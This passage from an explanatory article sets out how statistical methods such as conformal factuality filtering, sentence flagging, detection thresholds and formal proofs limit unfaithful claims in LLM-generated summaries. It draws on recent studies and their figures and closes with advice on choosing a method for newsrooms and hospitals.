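Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers, using claims they had checked with Google. At first, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% by removing around half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

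### Which summaries does the average cover?

The 90% is an average over all the summaries the method might process. If nine in ten summaries are short and 95% of those come out faithful, the method can meet its target even if only 45% of the long ones do. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) addresses this by setting a separate threshold for each group, which requires labelled examples from every group. The guarantee is still an average within each group.

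It is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers per dataset in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of error-free answers typically varied by about nine percentage points. Larger sets would reduce this variation.

The guarantee can fail if the new texts differ from the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text from smaller models. The share of error-free outputs sometimes fell below the target, and it dropped most on mathematics problems.

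They also replaced some correct claims in biographies based on Wikipedia pages with plausible false ones. The more claims they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought the results back up, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more outputs empty. A newspaper that switches to another summariser, or starts summarising a new kind of document, should therefore label new examples.

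### Empty answers count as successes

Because an empty text counts as faithful, the method can meet its target by deleting everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often this happens when a model answers questions from documents found over several rounds of search. Across two models and three sets of questions, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported without filtering. With a 95% target, this rose to 96% to 97%, but the method kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

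The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets, in percentages.

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Share of those that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions | 90 | 19.7 | 32.0 | 73.9 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 71.7 |
| TriviaQA | 80 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 80.7 |
| TriviaQA | 90 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
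| TriviaQA | 95 | 31.1 | 48.4 | 95.1 |

A higher target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it mostly produced more empty answers. Under the 95% target, only about 72% of the non-empty answers on Natural Questions could be trusted. That figure is rough because each test used only 30 questions, which left about three non-empty answers.

The scoring may explain part of the problem. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how similar they were to a retrieved document and how similar that document was to the question. These scores measure whether texts are about the same subject, not whether one implies the other. The claim that the council approved parking charges would probably score well against the sentence saying that the vote was postponed. Chen and colleagues had better results with small models trained to judge whether one text implies another. These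 models did at least as well as large language models and needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Flagging sentences instead of deleting them

A doctor may prefer a summary with its doubtful sentences marked to one with them removed. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that sets a threshold in a similar way but only flags the sentences below it. The goal is to limit the share of summaries that contain an unflagged, unsupported sentence.

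In tests on five collections of medical and biomedical texts, with a limit of 15%, the actual share was between 6% and 13%. The program flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. These figures rely on labels from GPT-5. When clinicians labelled 46 documents, the program caught 88% of the unsupported sentences they found.

The 15% limit is a share of all summaries, including the faithful ones. If 40% of summaries contain an error, the program could miss an error in more than a third of those (15/40) and still meet the limit. If half of all summaries come back with no flags, up to 30% of those unflagged summaries (15/50) could contain an error. A doctor who receives an unflagged summary therefore can't conclude that it has at least an 85% chance of being faithful.

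### Limiting false alarms or misses

A threshold can limit how often a detector flags faithful summaries or how often it passes unfaithful ones. The two limits behave differently as summaries get longer.

Suppose we want a detector to flag at most 5% of faithful summaries. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of claims, so that each claim in a 20-claim summary has a false alarm rate of 0.25%. The false alarm rate for the summary then can't exceed 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the detector's mistakes are correlated. But lowering the rate for each claim makes the detector miss more errors.

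The table shows how recall falls for a detector that catches 70% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5% per claim, assuming that its scores for faithful and unfaithful claims follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Claims in the summary | False alarm rate allowed per claim | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 1% | 44% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 18% |

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a related correction for a different problem. They combine several scores, each measuring how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. For each score, they calculate roughly what share of questions with reliable answers scored at least as high. A small share is evidence of hallucination.

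With five scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, Li and colleagues' rule flags the question if the smallest share is below about 0.9%, if the two smallest are both below about 1.8%, and so on, up to all five being below about 4.4%. (The exact cutoffs are slightly lower, to allow for a finite set of examples.) The rule limits how often the detector flags questions the model answers reliably, but not how often it misses questions the model answers unreliably. Li and colleagues tested it on question answering, not on the separate claims of a summary.

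Goo and colleagues instead limit the share of unsupported citations that the detector misses. They set its threshold so that it flags a chosen share, such as 95%, of the citations that people have labelled unsupported. If the unsupported citations in new texts are no harder to spot, the detector will miss at most 5% of them on average.

This limit also holds for whole summaries, without being divided among their claims. An unfaithful summary passes only if the detector misses every unfaithful claim in it, which can't be more likely than missing a particular one of them. If the detector misses any given unfaithful claim at most 5% of the time, it will pass at most 5% of unfaithful summaries, whatever their length.

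This kind of limit produces many false alarms. To catch 95% of errors, the detector in the table would have to flag 30% of faithful claims. If its mistakes are independent, fewer than one in a thousand faithful 20-claim summaries would get through without a flag. The limit is therefore practical only if the detector separates faithful from unfaithful claims very well, or if people can review its flags.

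### Restricting what a summary may say

A program can easily check a summary made entirely of quotations for invented text by searching the source for each quotation. VeriTrail's numbered sentences make this search unnecessary. If a model may only choose numbers, and a program prints the source sentences with those numbers, every sentence in the summary comes from the source.

Quotations can still mislead when put together, as in the Everest summary. They also can't combine information. If 12 residents spoke at a council meeting and nine opposed the parking charges, a summary made only of quotations couldn't report that most speakers were opposed unless a sentence in the minutes stated it. Choosing which sentences to quote is a separate problem. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) offers a statistical guarantee of completeness, meaning that a summary includes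 important content, but not of faithfulness.

A less severe restriction is to have the program fill in a form. A council summary might have fields for the date, the number of members present and the result of each vote, with every entry linked to the words that support it. A reviewer can check each field quickly and see whether any are blank. However, the program could still put a real figure in the wrong field, such as by entering the number of members present as the number who voted in favour.

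Formal logic allows stronger proofs, but only about statements that someone has already translated into it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system built around Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Other programs split an answer into claims and judge whether retrieved documents support or contradict each one. Lean can then prove statements about those judgments, such as that the system will block an answer if more than a set share of its claims are contradicted or disputed.

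The proof shows only that the system applied its rule correctly. Koomullil lists as assumptions that the list of claims is complete and that the judgments are right, so a reviewer knows what she still has to check. In a test with contradictions added on purpose, the system caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. But the rule tests for contradictions, so an invented detail that no document mentions could pass.

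If the source is already formal, a proof can cover more. Suppose a council keeps its attendance and votes in a database, and a program writes each sentence of the summary from a template such as "The motion passed by [number] votes to [number]." A second program can check the whole summary by looking up each number. But this check can't catch errors in the database's record of the meeting, and the summary can't report anything that has no template.

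### Choosing a method for the job

A publisher that only wants to reject bad summaries doesn't need a certificate. It can run a detector on every summary and have a person look at the evidence behind each flag. Reviewing a flag is usually quick for contradicted claims but takes longer for claims that lack support. A missed error is less serious if someone will check the remaining summaries later.

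Comparing two summarisers requires reliable error rates, and random samples are a good way to estimate them. Suppose one system gets 6% of its claims wrong and the other 3%. With 100 independently sampled claims from each, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by about three percentage points, which is as large as the true difference. With 1,000 from each, it would shift it by about one point. The same checker should judge both systems, because Goo and colleagues' results show that changing the checker can shift an error rate by more than that. People should also check some of its verdicts on each system, in case it misses more errors in one system's summaries.

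Approving a single summary for a high-stakes decision, such as a patient's treatment, requires the full list of claims and passages. A detector can prepare the list and mark the doubtful entries, but a person should check every entry and look for claims the list leaves out. At the annotation costs Metropolitansky and Larson report, checking 40 claims would cost $66 to $96. A second reviewer working separately would double the cost and probably catch some of the errors the first one missed. The hospital could also require exact quotations for details such as drug doses, or ask for a shorter summary, since checking ten claims takes about a quarter of the work.
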